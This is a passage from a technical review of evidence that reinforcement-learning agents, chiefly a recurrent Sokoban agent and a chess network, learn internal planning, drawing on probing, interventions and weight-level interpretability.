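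A language model with three billion weights showed the same pattern when trained on arithmetic puzzles with a reward for correct final answers in the required format. Training only on puzzles of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that difficulty. Mixing difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and mixing 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though that mix left out the hardest puzzles. Training only on very simple puzzles also failed.

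Two features make the chain task easier than planning in a hidden state. Each node has at most one link forward, so the transformer never has to compare two routes. The transformer also samples and writes every step, so the policy gradient can adjust that step's probability directly. In a recurrent network, the gradient has to pass through a product of matrices from one step to the next.

### Algorithmic alignment

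The architecture affects how much a network has to learn for each extra link. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, measure this by *algorithmic alignment*. Divide a network into n modules, and assign each module a function so that together the functions compute the right answer. Let Cᵢ be the number of examples needed to learn the i-th function to a given accuracy with a given probability. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if

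n × max Cᵢ ≤ M,

where a smaller M means better alignment.

The main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which is value iteration with costs in place of rewards. A module in a graph neural network has to learn only a single update, while an ordinary feedforward network has to learn the whole loop at once. A feedforward network can represent anything that a graph network can, so the difference is in learning. For a simpler task, adding up the squared differences between all pairs of objects, the bound on the number of examples is larger for the feedforward network by a factor of about the square of the number of objects, or about 400 for 20 objects.

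Repeating one update also seems to have an advantage by this measure. If an update takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten modules with separate weights give an M of 10,000, while one shared module gives 1,000.

Xu and colleagues prove that M examples are enough to learn the task to about the chosen accuracy if small changes in a module's inputs change its learning and its output only a little. They also assume that the modules are trained in sequence, each with the correct outputs for its own step. Deac and colleagues came close to this by giving a network the correct values after every update. An agent learning from reward has no such targets, because the environment doesn't show what the hidden state should contain after each internal step.

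The theorem therefore avoids the problem of assigning credit to hidden steps by assuming labels for them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are missing in practice and leave the theory of end-to-end training to later work. Their experiments did train networks end to end, and on tasks like shortest paths, only graph networks with enough iterations generalised. Good alignment is a sound reason to choose a recurrent network with local links, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to plan when trained on reward.

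### When thinking costs a move

An agent with a fixed N gives up no moves to think, but an agent that must give up a move needs a larger return to make up for the delay. Hanna and Corrado analyse this second case in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* by adding a *thought state* to the state of the world. At each time step, the agent takes either a real action or a thought action. A thought action changes only the thought state and brings no reward, but the discount γ still applies. They assume that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent might think merely to postpone a penalty.

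An optimal policy never uses thinking steps. If it used k of them before an action, it could take that action immediately instead and avoid discounting the later reward by a factor of γᵏ. Thinking can therefore increase the discounted reward only while the policy is suboptimal.

Hanna and Corrado study policy improvement, which picks the best action in each state assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. They prove that policy improvement selects a thought only if the old policy already does better from the new thought state than from the current one. The improvement has to outweigh the delay, so at γ = 0.97 the new thought state must be worth at least 3% more than the best real action.

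In one example, an agent in a corridor has two thought states. Its initial policy walks away from the goal in the first state and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the second state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it walks straight there without thinking. The Sokoban agent also benefited less from thinking steps on medium levels late in training, though that has other possible explanations.

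The initial policy must already contain behaviour that a thought can trigger. Suppose the agent's first sub-policy reaches the goal with probability 0.001 and another reaches it with probability 0.1. If the agent has a 0.1 probability of switching to the better one by thinking, its chance of reaching the goal rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. Hanna and Corrado prove that in such cases thinking lowers an upper bound on the *effective horizon*, a measure of how hard it is for an agent to discover reward.

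They tested this in a five-by-five grid. Agents first learned by imitation to go to whichever of two corners a signal indicated, and some could also produce the signals themselves. The agents then had to visit both corners in order, and were rewarded only if they completed the whole task. Pretrained agents that could produce the signals learned much faster than those that couldn't, and ended up signalling one corner, walking there, then signalling the other and walking there. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, whether or not they could signal.

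The theory applies only loosely to internal steps. In the model, the effects of a thought are fixed and the agent learns when to use it, whereas in a DRC gradient descent also changes what each step does. The best policy in the model can store the right action for every state, which a network can't do in Sokoban. Thinking might therefore stay useful for a network of limited size, a possibility Hanna and Corrado leave open. Both their theorem and that of Ran-Milo and colleagues depend on some useful tendency being present before reward training starts. A DRC starts with random weights and gets its initial advantage from the connections between neighbouring squares.

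### What favours a shortcut

Even when suitable weights exist and the tasks are varied, training may produce a simpler rule if that rule earns enough reward. Ye and colleagues show how this depends on a network's capacity. They trained networks with L layers, which can join up to 3ᴸ links, to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. If the weights are nonnegative and treat all nodes alike, they divide into two parts. One part joins links into longer paths. The other counts each node's links and predicts that two nodes with many links are connected, whether or not a path exists.

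The joining part and the counting rule both grow at first. In one run, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, which part survives depends on the training data. Disconnected graphs weaken the counting rule, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Connected graphs with paths too long for the network strengthen it, because the joining part can't reach the right answer. The analysis covers hidden layers with separate weights, trained on correct answers.

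Ordinary two-layer transformers behaved as this predicts. After training on random graphs with 20 nodes, they were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in such a chain has nine links, which two layers can handle. The transformers learned to handle the chains when Ye and colleagues trained them only on graphs within their capacity.

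The training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network can join three links, but when its training graphs had paths of at most two links, it did not extend the method to three. When the graphs included paths of four links, the network had difficulty learning the method at all. Hard examples are useful up to the limit of what the network can compute. A small share of graphs beyond that limit did little harm, but many can lead the network to learn the wrong rule.

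Similarly, if many Sokoban levels need more computation than an agent can do in its few internal steps, the agent may earn more reward by pushing boxes to the nearest target than by following an unfinished plan. A hidden state that carries over between moves reduces the pressure to learn this shortcut, because the agent can finish the computation later.

Training on many different levels discourages memorising. The replicated DRC(3,3) has only about 1.4 weights per training level, so it has little capacity to store a separate solution for each. It can still learn rules that work on thousands of levels, so variety discourages a shortcut only if the training tasks include enough cases where the shortcut fails.

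Penalties can also favour the shortcut, as those on weights and activity seem to have done in Jensen and colleagues' simpler tasks. For an agent that pauses to think, the discount and the penalty for each move have a similar effect. Neither applies to the internal steps of an agent that has a fixed number of them between moves, but the gradient still passes back through fewer steps for a rule that needs one step than for a rule that needs nine.

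### How far the theorems are from a Sokoban agent

None of these theorems covers a recurrent agent that learns a task like Sokoban by policy gradient. The table compares their settings with what such a theorem would need.

| Setting | Training signal | Steps | Same weights at every step | Choice between routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations | Correct answers | Hidden layers | No | No |
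| Connectivity of graphs | Correct answers | Hidden layers | No | No |
| Algorithmic alignment | Correct output of each module | Hidden modules | Not required | Not required |
| Two chains | Reward for the final node | Written tokens | Yes | No |
| Thought states | Reward | Chosen thoughts | No network | Yes |
| Recurrent Sokoban agent | Reward | Hidden updates | Yes | Yes |

The two-chain theorem comes closest, but its proof doesn't carry over easily to Sokoban. Ran-Milo and colleagues can describe the transformer's entire behaviour by the probabilities of going forward, going backward and switching chains, because all nodes are interchangeable. But in Sokoban, a corner and an open square call for different moves, and each push changes which moves are possible next. The hidden state also holds many numbers instead of a single current node, and the gradient has to pass through every update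 of it.

A theorem for Sokoban would also need a way to define easy levels. In the chain task, the distance to the end is enough. Solution length is not enough in Sokoban, because a short solution may require the agent to foresee a blocked target several pushes ahead, and a long one may be mostly walking.

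## Testing whether a trained network plans

No theorem shows that reward training produces a planner in a game like Sokoban, so the claim that a given agent plans has to rest on tests of that agent. Behavioural tests are the easiest, since they need only a record of the agent's moves. Tests of the network's hidden activity take more work, but they can distinguish between explanations that predict the same moves.

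### What behaviour can show

An agent that plans should do better with more time. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues trained solves 97.3% of new unfiltered levels, and it solves more medium and hard levels when given thinking steps. An agent that doesn't plan might also benefit, because its hidden state contains nothing about the level at the start of an episode, and if it combines many learned rules, their outputs may take several internal steps to settle.

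To test this further, Bush and colleagues built levels in which the thinking time needed should depend on distance. A dead-end corridor has a box and a target at its far end. Another target lies in the entrance with a box next to it, and the agent starts beside that box. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. There were 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor 2 squares long, one step when the corridor was 6 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

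Each extra thinking step seems to let the agent look about four squares further, although local messages could cross nine squares in that time. Stored responses wouldn't obviously produce such a regular pattern, but a mechanism simpler than planning could. The network might pass a warning from square to square that a corridor has an unfinished box further inside, and avoid closing the corridor if the warning has reached its entrance. Information would then travel as it does in a planner, without the agent forming a route.

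An agent that solves longer or altered problems, such as the seven-box levels of Guez and colleagues, has not just memorised solutions, but it may be applying general rules rather than planning. Blocking the agent's route with a new wall is also a weak test, because the agent sees the whole board at every environment step and could find another way by applying its usual rules to the new board. Rerouting is better evidence of planning when the new route begins with a move that looks bad in isolation, though it is hard to be sure that the move does not come from a learned rule.

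### Reading a plan square by square

The DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the board, so Bush and colleagues expected any plan to be stored square by square. They defined two concepts that a planner could use:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

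Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up onto a target. The box's starting square and the next one have the value "right", the square where it turns has "up", and the target has "never". These values depend on what the agent will do, so the researchers let it finish each episode before labelling the squares.

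They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. The smallest probe reads only the 32 memory values at one square. For each of the five classes, it multiplies those values by a list of 32 weights and adds up the results, then predicts the class with the highest total. With only 160 weights, it can't do much computation of its own. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from 1,000 episodes on other levels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the observation, which shows what is on each square at that moment.

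The agent never touches most squares again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. The F1 score for a class is high only if the probe finds most of the cases in that class and is usually right when it predicts that class. The table shows the macro F1 score, calculated from the researchers' results for each class.

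| Probe input | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3 × 3 patch | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A larger patch doubles the baseline's score but raises the other scores only slightly, so most of the information about a square is at the matching position in the hidden state.

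The baseline is weak because a linear probe given only one square of the board has no information about the walls around it, while the hidden activity at that square already contains information from much of the board. The gap in accuracy shows that the network has computed something that predicts its behaviour, but a network that followed a good set of rules without planning would do that too. A probe on an untrained network of the same shape would be a stricter comparison.

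The same method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan as a timed list, with one action for each upcoming move. They trained probes that read a whole layer to predict the agent's action from one to ten moves ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the observation, despite having 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The agent therefore seems to store its plan by place, unlike the spacetime attractor of Jensen and colleagues, which has separate units for each delay. Storage by place leaves out some of the order. For example, if the agent will cross a square three times, the concept records only the next crossing.

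### How the decoded plan develops

A planner should also improve its plan before it moves. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 extra internal steps. The macro F1 score rose over these steps for both concepts in all three layers.

The score compares the decoded plan with what the agent later does, so it measures how well the plan predicts behaviour, not how good the plan is. The score would also rise if an agent were settling on a bad route. The probes may be less reliable in the first few steps, because they were trained on activity at the end of each environment step, mostly when the hidden state had been developing for some time.

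On some levels, the decoded route grows forward from a box, on others backward from a target, and several routes can grow during one internal step. On one level, the first route takes a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The agent could not follow this route, because the box would block the corridor and the agent could not get to the box's left side to push it right. Over the next few internal steps, a longer route replaces it. On another level, the routes initially lead two boxes to the same target, which is the only target one of the boxes can reach. The other box's route then switches to a different target.

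Bush and colleagues regard these changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. When they added a wall across a planned route during play, the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of the five examples shown. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. In levels where the agent was absent from the board, routes between boxes and targets still formed, though some later vanished without explanation. An agent that only reacted to its own surroundings would not be expected to produce these routes.

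### Changing the plan

If the decoded plan guides the agent, changing it should change the agent's moves. The weights that a probe uses for a class also give a direction in the 32 memory values, and the researchers added this list of weights, w, to the memory at a chosen square:

g ← g + w.

The researchers used two sets of 200 levels, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-built levels. In one set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route at every environment step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had made that move. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar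 size. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five sets of vectors.

| Layer | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

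Random vectors sometimes worked well at changing the agent's route, which suggests that disturbing activity along the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing, despite its lower success rate, because random vectors almost never produced it.

The "never" vectors could still be working like an imaginary wall, which the agent avoids by its usual rules. To check this, the researchers added only the direction vectors. Success fell in both sets of levels, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's, so the box result depends less on blocking the short route.

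Another experiment is harder for the sceptic to explain. It used 200 levels like those with the dead-end corridor, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps. At the corridor entrance, Bush and colleagues added a vector for the direction in which the agent would have to enter. When they did this in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, even though they had added nothing at the box's own square. Adding a vector for the correct push direction at the box's square in the same layer worked no better than adding a random vector. In the third layer, the push direction worked much better than the entry direction.

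So a planned later move changed the agent's first push. A local rule such as "keep boxes off squares that I will walk through" could explain this, but applying that rule already involves checking the next push against a later part of the plan. This result is the study's best evidence that the agent uses predicted consequences to choose an action.

The researchers also followed the agent through the first 50 million transitions of training, saving a copy after every million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. Copies with higher probe scores gained more from thinking, as did copies whose decoded plans improved more over the 15 extra internal steps. The correlation is strong, but many abilities improve early in training, so any two of them would correlate. The result mainly rules out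 the possibility that the agent benefits from extra time long before its plans appear.

### Planning without repeated steps

In the appendices of the same paper, Bush and colleagues apply the method to other agents. They report evidence of planning in a DRC with one layer and nine internal steps, in a DRC with nine layers and a single step, and in a residual network, which has no hidden state to carry over and no repeated update.

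Repeated internal steps are therefore not necessary for a plan to form in Sokoban. The residual network is the clearer example, because the DRC with nine layers still repeats its computation from one environment step to the next. The residual network could carry out a few rounds of search in successive layers, as a hand-built transformer can, but it can't continue the search after it moves. This limited search depth would explain why it did much worse than the DRC on medium levels in the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, but differences in how easily the two networks train would also explain it.

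The evidence for Mini PacMan, a small maze game, is preliminary probing results for a DRC. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits their method unusually well because the squares of the board are an obvious place for the network to store a plan and for researchers to look for one.

### Lookahead in a chess network

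Chess has the same advantage. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They removed the program's external search and examined a single pass through the network. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights and 15 layers, none of them repeated. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It was trained by supervised learning on the results of searches by an earlier version of the program. It can therefore be evidence that lookahead forms inside a network without repeated layers, but not that reward alone would produce it.

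The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. Each has one winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. To find where Leela stores the information it uses, they used *activation patching*. They ran Leela on a slightly altered board, copied the activity of one square in one layer into the run on the original board, and measured how much the preference for the right move fell.

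In the tenth layer, the square where a piece would land on the third move, the player's second, mattered far more than most others. Patching it reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 squares not otherwise involved reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting the single attention weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though the network has about 1.5 million such weights. A probe found the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

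These results come from puzzles that favour lookahead, and Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) studied later moves and alternative lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Probes could still identify the squares the player would move to on the fifth and seventh moves, though accuracy for the seventh was low. In puzzles with two good lines, altering the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it compares lines. But the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The attention head in the twelfth layer was most important when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less important in other types.

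A working lookahead mechanism doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed each layer's activity directly to Leela's output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, this gave the right move at an intermediate layer but a different move at the final layer. Patching results followed the same pattern in these puzzles as in solved puzzles, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved ones. Zeroing the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified also reduced the preference for the right move.

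The late layers seem to favour safe moves. About 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. In a general set of puzzles, the same change also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so part of the effect may be a general bias towards attacking moves, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. The result still matters for the definition of planning, because the lookahead influences the network's preferences in these positions, as a plan should, but an observer who used it to predict the network's move would be wrong.

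### Foraging agents

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker case. Its agents see only a small part of a 96 × 96 grid, where they must find food that runs out, drink, sleep and avoid predators to survive. The main agent is a gated recurrent network with 512 units, trained by policy gradient with no separate transition model. It first explores in widening loops, then returns to places it has visited, and it prefers food patches where it has eaten less. A version without recurrence did much worse.

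To measure how far ahead the agents plan, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts an agent's later displacement from its current hidden state. They trained the model on the first three quarters of each episode, tested it on the last quarter and compared its errors with those of a baseline that uses average displacement. They describe the agents' behaviour as planning-like.

This kind of prediction can succeed even if the agent has no plan. An agent that has walked east for ten steps will probably be further east five steps later, so a record of its direction is enough to predict its position better than an average would. Returning to a good food patch requires memory but not planning, because the agent could store a single value for each patch and head for the best one. In some runs, the researchers also trained the network to report the agent's position, which makes positions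 easier to decode whether or not the agent plans. Simmons-Edler and colleagues show that a network without a map can learn to remember places and choose among them. To show that it plans, they would also need to test whether changing the decoded future position changes where the agent goes, and whether the agent considers routes it doesn't take.

### Objections to the probing evidence

A probe can find information that the network never uses. In chess, Cruz could decode the opponent's moves from the hidden activity, but patching the squares involved gave no clear sign that the network relies on that information. The Sokoban interventions are good evidence of use, since adding the probes' own vectors changes the agent's route as predicted. But they don't show that the agent normally uses those vectors in the same way, because an intervention can push activity into patterns that never occur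 in play. Success fell when the researchers made the vectors too large.

The researchers also chose which concepts to probe for, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent has no plan. The probes might have missed a plan stored in some other form. Even when the score is high, the probes may pick up a simplified version of what the network represents. Bush and colleagues tried several alternative concepts. Scores rose only slightly when the probes predicted whether the agent would use a square again but not the direction, so the network does encode directions as well. The single-square probes scored lower when they predicted how the agent leaves a square instead of how it enters. These comparisons support the chosen concepts over close variants, but they didn't test very different ones. Tracing the computation through the weights depends less on a guess about what the network represents.

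It is still hardest to establish that the agent evaluates its plans. The examples of plans that change after meeting a problem come from levels the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, with five shown for each kind of change. We can't tell from these examples how often the agent keeps a bad plan. An update that only removes inconsistent arrows and joins the rest into connected routes might produce the same pictures without comparing how good two routes are.

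That objection is weaker in Sokoban, where a route that lets the agent finish the level is better than one that doesn't. A process that reliably removes impossible routes is therefore a crude form of evaluation, whatever its mechanism. The corridor experiments also give quantitative evidence that a distant consequence changes the first push. It is reasonable to conclude that this agent plans in the looser sense that Bush and colleagues defined. There is strong evidence that it forms plans and acts on them, but little that it ranks several workable plans by their outcomes. A stronger test would offer the agent two workable routes on many levels, change the predicted outcome of one in the hidden state, and count how often the agent switches plans.

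The table gives the most that each kind of evidence can support on its own.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Thinking steps raise the success rate | The network makes use of extra internal steps |
| Longer corridors require more thinking steps | Information about distant squares arrives gradually |
| The agent solves longer or altered problems | It has not simply memorised solutions |
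| Probes predict future moves better from hidden activity than from the observation | The hidden state contains information about later behaviour |
| The decoded plan predicts behaviour better after more internal steps | The network develops this information before it acts |
| Probe vectors redirect the agent and random vectors rarely do | The decoded activity can control behaviour |
| Adding a later move to the plan changes the first action to fit | The network takes a planned future into account when it acts |
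| Changing a plan's predicted outcome makes the agent switch plans, on many levels | The network evaluates its plans |

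## Reading the learned planning procedure from the weights

Interventions can show that a network uses a plan without showing how it builds one. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of that process through the weights of a DRC(3,3) that the same group had trained on Sokoban, from reward alone, for its 2024 replication. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

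Its hidden state has 96 *channels*, 32 in each of the three layers. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected each channel by hand and guessed its purpose. They then looked at the *kernels*, the small grids of convolution weights that connect one channel to another, and tested their guesses by altering activity or weights.

### Channels that store directions

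A *path channel* represents one or more directions of movement. Strong activity in a box-right channel at some square means a box on that square will move right at some point. A chain of active squares makes up a route, so a long route takes no more memory at any one square than a short one.

| Group | Channels | What strong activity indicates | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square | 86.3% |
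| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Several directions at once | – |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The coming move | 98.9% |
| Next action, over the whole board | 4 | The coming move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear | – |

Some channels mark a planned move with negative numbers, and many are shifted by a square or two from the board. The researchers corrected for both.

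For the last column, they changed the activity of a group of channels at 10,000 moves so that the agent would make a different move if the labels were right. The scores near 99% are weak evidence about planning, because those eight channels feed the output almost directly. The 86.3% for the box channels is more informative. The test included moves in which the agent was pushing a box, which lowered the score for the agent channels because they matter only when it is not. In the same kind of test, probes from the 2024 paper scored 82.5% for box moves and only 20.7% for agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes also gave weight to channels that predict the plan but do not represent it.

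The box and agent channels divide further by time. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves from ten to fifty steps ahead. Together they predict these moves with an AUC above 95%. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen square where the move will happen has a higher score than a randomly chosen square where it won't.) Dividing the channels by time partly makes up for a weakness of storing a plan by place, which is that one square may need to hold two different moves. If one box will cross a square moving right and another will later cross it moving down, the short-term channel holds "right" while a long-term channel holds "down".

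### Growing a route from both ends

The network starts its routes from its input. The encoder has no nonlinear units, so the researchers could merge its layers with the first weights of each gate into single kernels of 9 × 9 squares. Many of these kernels respond to the agent, a box or a target, and some respond to a target a few squares away in a particular direction. These kernels place short pieces of route at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Each kernel reaches four squares each way and the playing area is only eight squares across, so a good part of an easy route can appear at once.

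*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these pieces. Let R(i, j) be the activity for "push right" at row i and column j, and D(i, j) the activity for "push down". Without the gates, one update has roughly the form

R(i, j) ← a R(i, j−1) + b R(i, j+1) + c D(i−1, j) + …

The term with a extends a route forwards, because a box that goes right from column j−1 arrives in column j and can go right again. The term with b extends it backwards, from a square already on the route to the square a box would have come from. The term with c makes a turn, since a box pushed down from the row above arrives at (i, j) and may then go right. The omitted terms cover the other turns. Turning weights are much smaller than straight ones, so a route tends to continue in a straight line until something stops it, normally a signal at a target or obstacle.

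These kernels encode where each action leads, so they are part of a transition model, although nobody trained the network to predict anything about the next state. Like the relation matrices in a hand-written planner, the backward kernel fetches a number from the square that an action leads to.

Each of the three layers has its own path channels, so a route can grow by more than one square in an internal step. On one 20 × 20 level, routes had grown seven to ten squares from the box and the target by the fourth internal step.

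### Negative activity at obstacles

Extension alone would also build routes that lead nowhere. The gates produce strongly negative activity on wall squares, and the extension kernels pass on negative activity just as they do positive activity. Negative activity at one end of a route therefore spreads along the route and erases it.

For example, in the 20 × 20 level, a route grew backwards from the target to a junction where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on because the weights for that direction were larger. It then met a wall, turned, and met another wall. Negative activity from the second wall travelled back along the route to the junction and weakened this branch until the one that turned at the junction could grow. The new branch joined the piece coming from the box and completed the route. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the first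 branch survived, and the final plan went through the wall.

The researchers repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when activity at a planned square fell by more than half just after activity at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. So negative activity accounts for most of the erasures in long-term plans, at least among these cases, which were chosen because they looked like erasures of this type. In the short-term channels, competition between directions also lowers activity, and they believe that learned rules for keeping boxes out of hopeless positions do too.

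### Competition between directions

Two routes may be possible, but the agent can follow only one. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another while each reinforces itself. A small lead therefore grows until only one direction remains, which approximates taking a maximum. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so they can store a later move at a square without an earlier move suppressing it. Once the box has made the earlier move, the inhibition stops and the later move passes into the short-term channel.

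Taufeeque and colleagues follow the contest on a level where a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The routes are equally long. Counting internal steps from the start of the episode, the procedure runs as follows:

- By the second step, both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active at the box's square.
- From the second to the eighth, straight and turning kernels fill in the routes from both ends.
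- At the sixth, just before the agent's second move, "down" wins at the box's square.

The extension kernels then carry the result along the route, strengthening the squares consistent with the first move. The researchers also set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active, as expected if those kernels select between them.

"Down" won because its channel reinforces itself slightly more than the channel for "right" does. The routes are equally good, so this fixed bias in the weights does no harm here, but it alone determined which route the network took.

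### Turning the route into a move

A box's route determines where the agent has to stand. To push a box down, the agent must be on the square above it, and the kernels that link a box-down channel to an agent-down channel copy the activity one square up. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the box it needs to reach.

Four more channels pick out the move planned at the agent's current square. A pooling operation copies that move to every square of the board, where the output layers read it. When the next image arrives, the encoder's response to the agent and boxes in their new positions has the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the moves already made. Because the plan is stored by place, it only loses one square at a time and doesn't have to shift after each move as the timed path in a spacetime attractor does.

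### Removing and strengthening parts

To test how much the agent depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared what these channels had stored from earlier moves. They replaced each channel's activity with what the network would compute from the previous image alone, starting from an empty hidden state. The channels could still react to the board.

| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
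|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row is the fair comparison with the last row because both remove the same number of channels. Most of the work the network carries over from one move to the next is evidently stored in the path channels. The table also measures how much the agent gains from continuing an old plan.

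A separate test showed which part of the LSTM units holds the plan. Resetting their memory c to its average value at the start of each environment step lowered performance by 21%, but doing the same to their output h left the network unable to solve any levels. The network therefore stores most of its plan in h, which the convolutions read, and relies much less on c, the memory LSTM units were designed around.

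One failure is also predictable from the weights. On boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, the activity of a route fades as the route gets longer, and the original network can't extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. It solves a zigzag level up to 15 × 15 but fails on larger ones. The original output layers fit only one board size, so a small probe chose the moves on larger boards. Multiplying the kernels that read the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the false branch, as expected if fading is the cause.

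The paper's main text gives the size of this change as a factor of 1.4 for the 40 × 40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network strengthened by 1.4 trapped in a loop, with activity elsewhere changing chaotically. The appendix's figure is more plausible. If each extension passes on 80% of the activity, ignoring the gates, about 4% is left after 15 squares. A factor of 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54%. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activity grows more than fivefold and negative signals may no longer be able to erase a bad route. Whichever factor is right, the experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers repaired a failure by changing the part they thought had caused it.

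### The same structure in other training runs

Because one network might have learned an unusual solution, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights. This time a program labelled the channels by how well they predicted later moves. It found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels in each new network, including both short-term and long-term channels. These counts are approximate, because the program's box and agent labels on the original network agreed with the hand-made ones at an F1 score of 73.7%. All four new networks had forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions.

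These results describe averages over many kernels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that connect box-down channels in the main network, most lacked the ideal pattern. The update above therefore describes what the kernels do together, and a reader would probably not recognise it in a randomly chosen kernel.

Competition between directions appears early in training. Between 10 and 19 million environment steps, less than 1% of the way through the run, the average weights linking a direction to itself became positive and those linking it to other directions became negative. The researchers describe this as a rapid transition, but their measure reaches its maximum as soon as both signs are right, however small the weights are. The weights kept growing long afterwards. Most of the benefit from thinking steps in the 2024 replication came within the first 70 million steps, so the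 timing is consistent with the idea that competition contributed to that benefit.

### Comparison with value iteration

Like value iteration, the learned procedure spreads information about a goal through local links, one action at a time, and uses it to choose a direction at distant squares. The two differ mostly in what their numbers represent.

| | Value iteration | Learned procedure |
|---|---|---|
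| Stored at each square | The best discounted reward from there | The strength of each planned direction |
| Where spreading starts | At the reward | At targets, boxes and the agent |
| Choice of direction | The largest value | Mutual inhibition |
| Why short routes win | The discount lowers distant values | They usually connect first |
| Effect of a bad starting state | Shrinks with every update | Can decide the outcome |

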